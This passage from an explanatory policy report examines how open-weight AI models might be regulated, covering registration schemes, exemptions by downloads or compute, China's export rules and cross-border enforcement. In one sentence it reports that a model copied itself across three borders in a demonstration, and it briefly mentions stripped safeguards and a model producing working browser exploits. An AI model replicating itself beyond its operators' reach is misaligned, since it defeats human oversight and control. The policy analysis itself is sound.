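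Commercial interests affect both sides of this debate. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter against restrictions on open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says that most of the major companies backing the letter have a business interest in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI, which face cheaper Chinese competitors, have privately lobbied to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI signed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied supporting a ban. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post in favour of open weights, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

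Finally, the rules might bind only people who choose to follow them. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to commit a crime won't register the modified model. This is a strong objection to relying on registration to stop deliberate misuse. It matters less for accidental faults, because developers who pass them on mostly mean no harm and would want to hear about a recall.

### Lighter duties

A regulator could exempt models that few people use. Only about 3 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, or 97,940, have more than 100 downloads. If automatic tests took an hour per model, 100 machines could test these in about six weeks, whereas testing every model on the site would take more than three years. The platform could run the tests, so hobbyists would have no extra work. But a dangerous model could do harm before its hundredth download, or spread somewhere that nobody counts downloads.

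Exemptions by capability are harder to design. China's draft export rules, summarised in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), would restrict the weights of models that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, have at least 2 trillion weights, or rank in the world's top ten for certain abilities. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a seventeenth of the compute threshold. GLM-5.2 has well under 2 trillion weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three borders in the Palisade demonstration, would probably meet none of the three criteria, so a regulator concerned about replication would have to test for it directly.

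*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes using risk assessments to determine how openly a developer may release each model. These assessments could identify a small model with a dangerous skill. But the paper finds no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, so for now two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Registration without prior approval would give no one a veto over releases. A developer would file a provenance record and test results, then release the model the same day. Officials could not block a dangerous release, but they would know whom to contact and which derived models to check.

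China has introduced something similar for exports. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register before exporting the technologies on the draft list. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, explains that registration is meant to gather information and guard against risks, and is separate from an export licence. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) relays a report of 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the process for releasing models openly. Registration can evidently be quick for large companies, but this is little evidence of how an amateur would cope. The same announcement proposed licences for the most advanced models, so critics could reasonably fear that registration will lead to mandatory approval.

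### Does one permissive country undo the scheme?

A file published in one country can reach every other country within hours. If the United States required a review and another country did not, anyone could release a modified model from that country. American law could still apply to American platforms, cloud companies and businesses that use the model, but it could not stop private downloads. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would also do little about domestic misuse, and would destroy open access by making developers check who their users are.

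How much a permissive country weakens the rules depends on what its developers can build. Few companies can train a base model near the frontier, and most of the strongest open ones now come from China. If China and the United States both restricted the release of dangerous base models, a third country without such a developer could host old models and modified versions of them, but could not quickly supply a new frontier model. If either country declined, the other's restrictions would delay the release of dangerous open models by only the few months that open models lag behind the frontier.

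China may not remain permissive. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing it, but Epoch AI found that the model could still produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The draft Chinese rules would also exempt technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release, and might authorise other open releases automatically, so they could leave much of the open-weight supply unrestricted.

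Modifying models is much harder to contain than training new base models because it needs little equipment. An international agreement might limit which new models people can start from, but people in any country could keep fine-tuning and merging the ones they already have.
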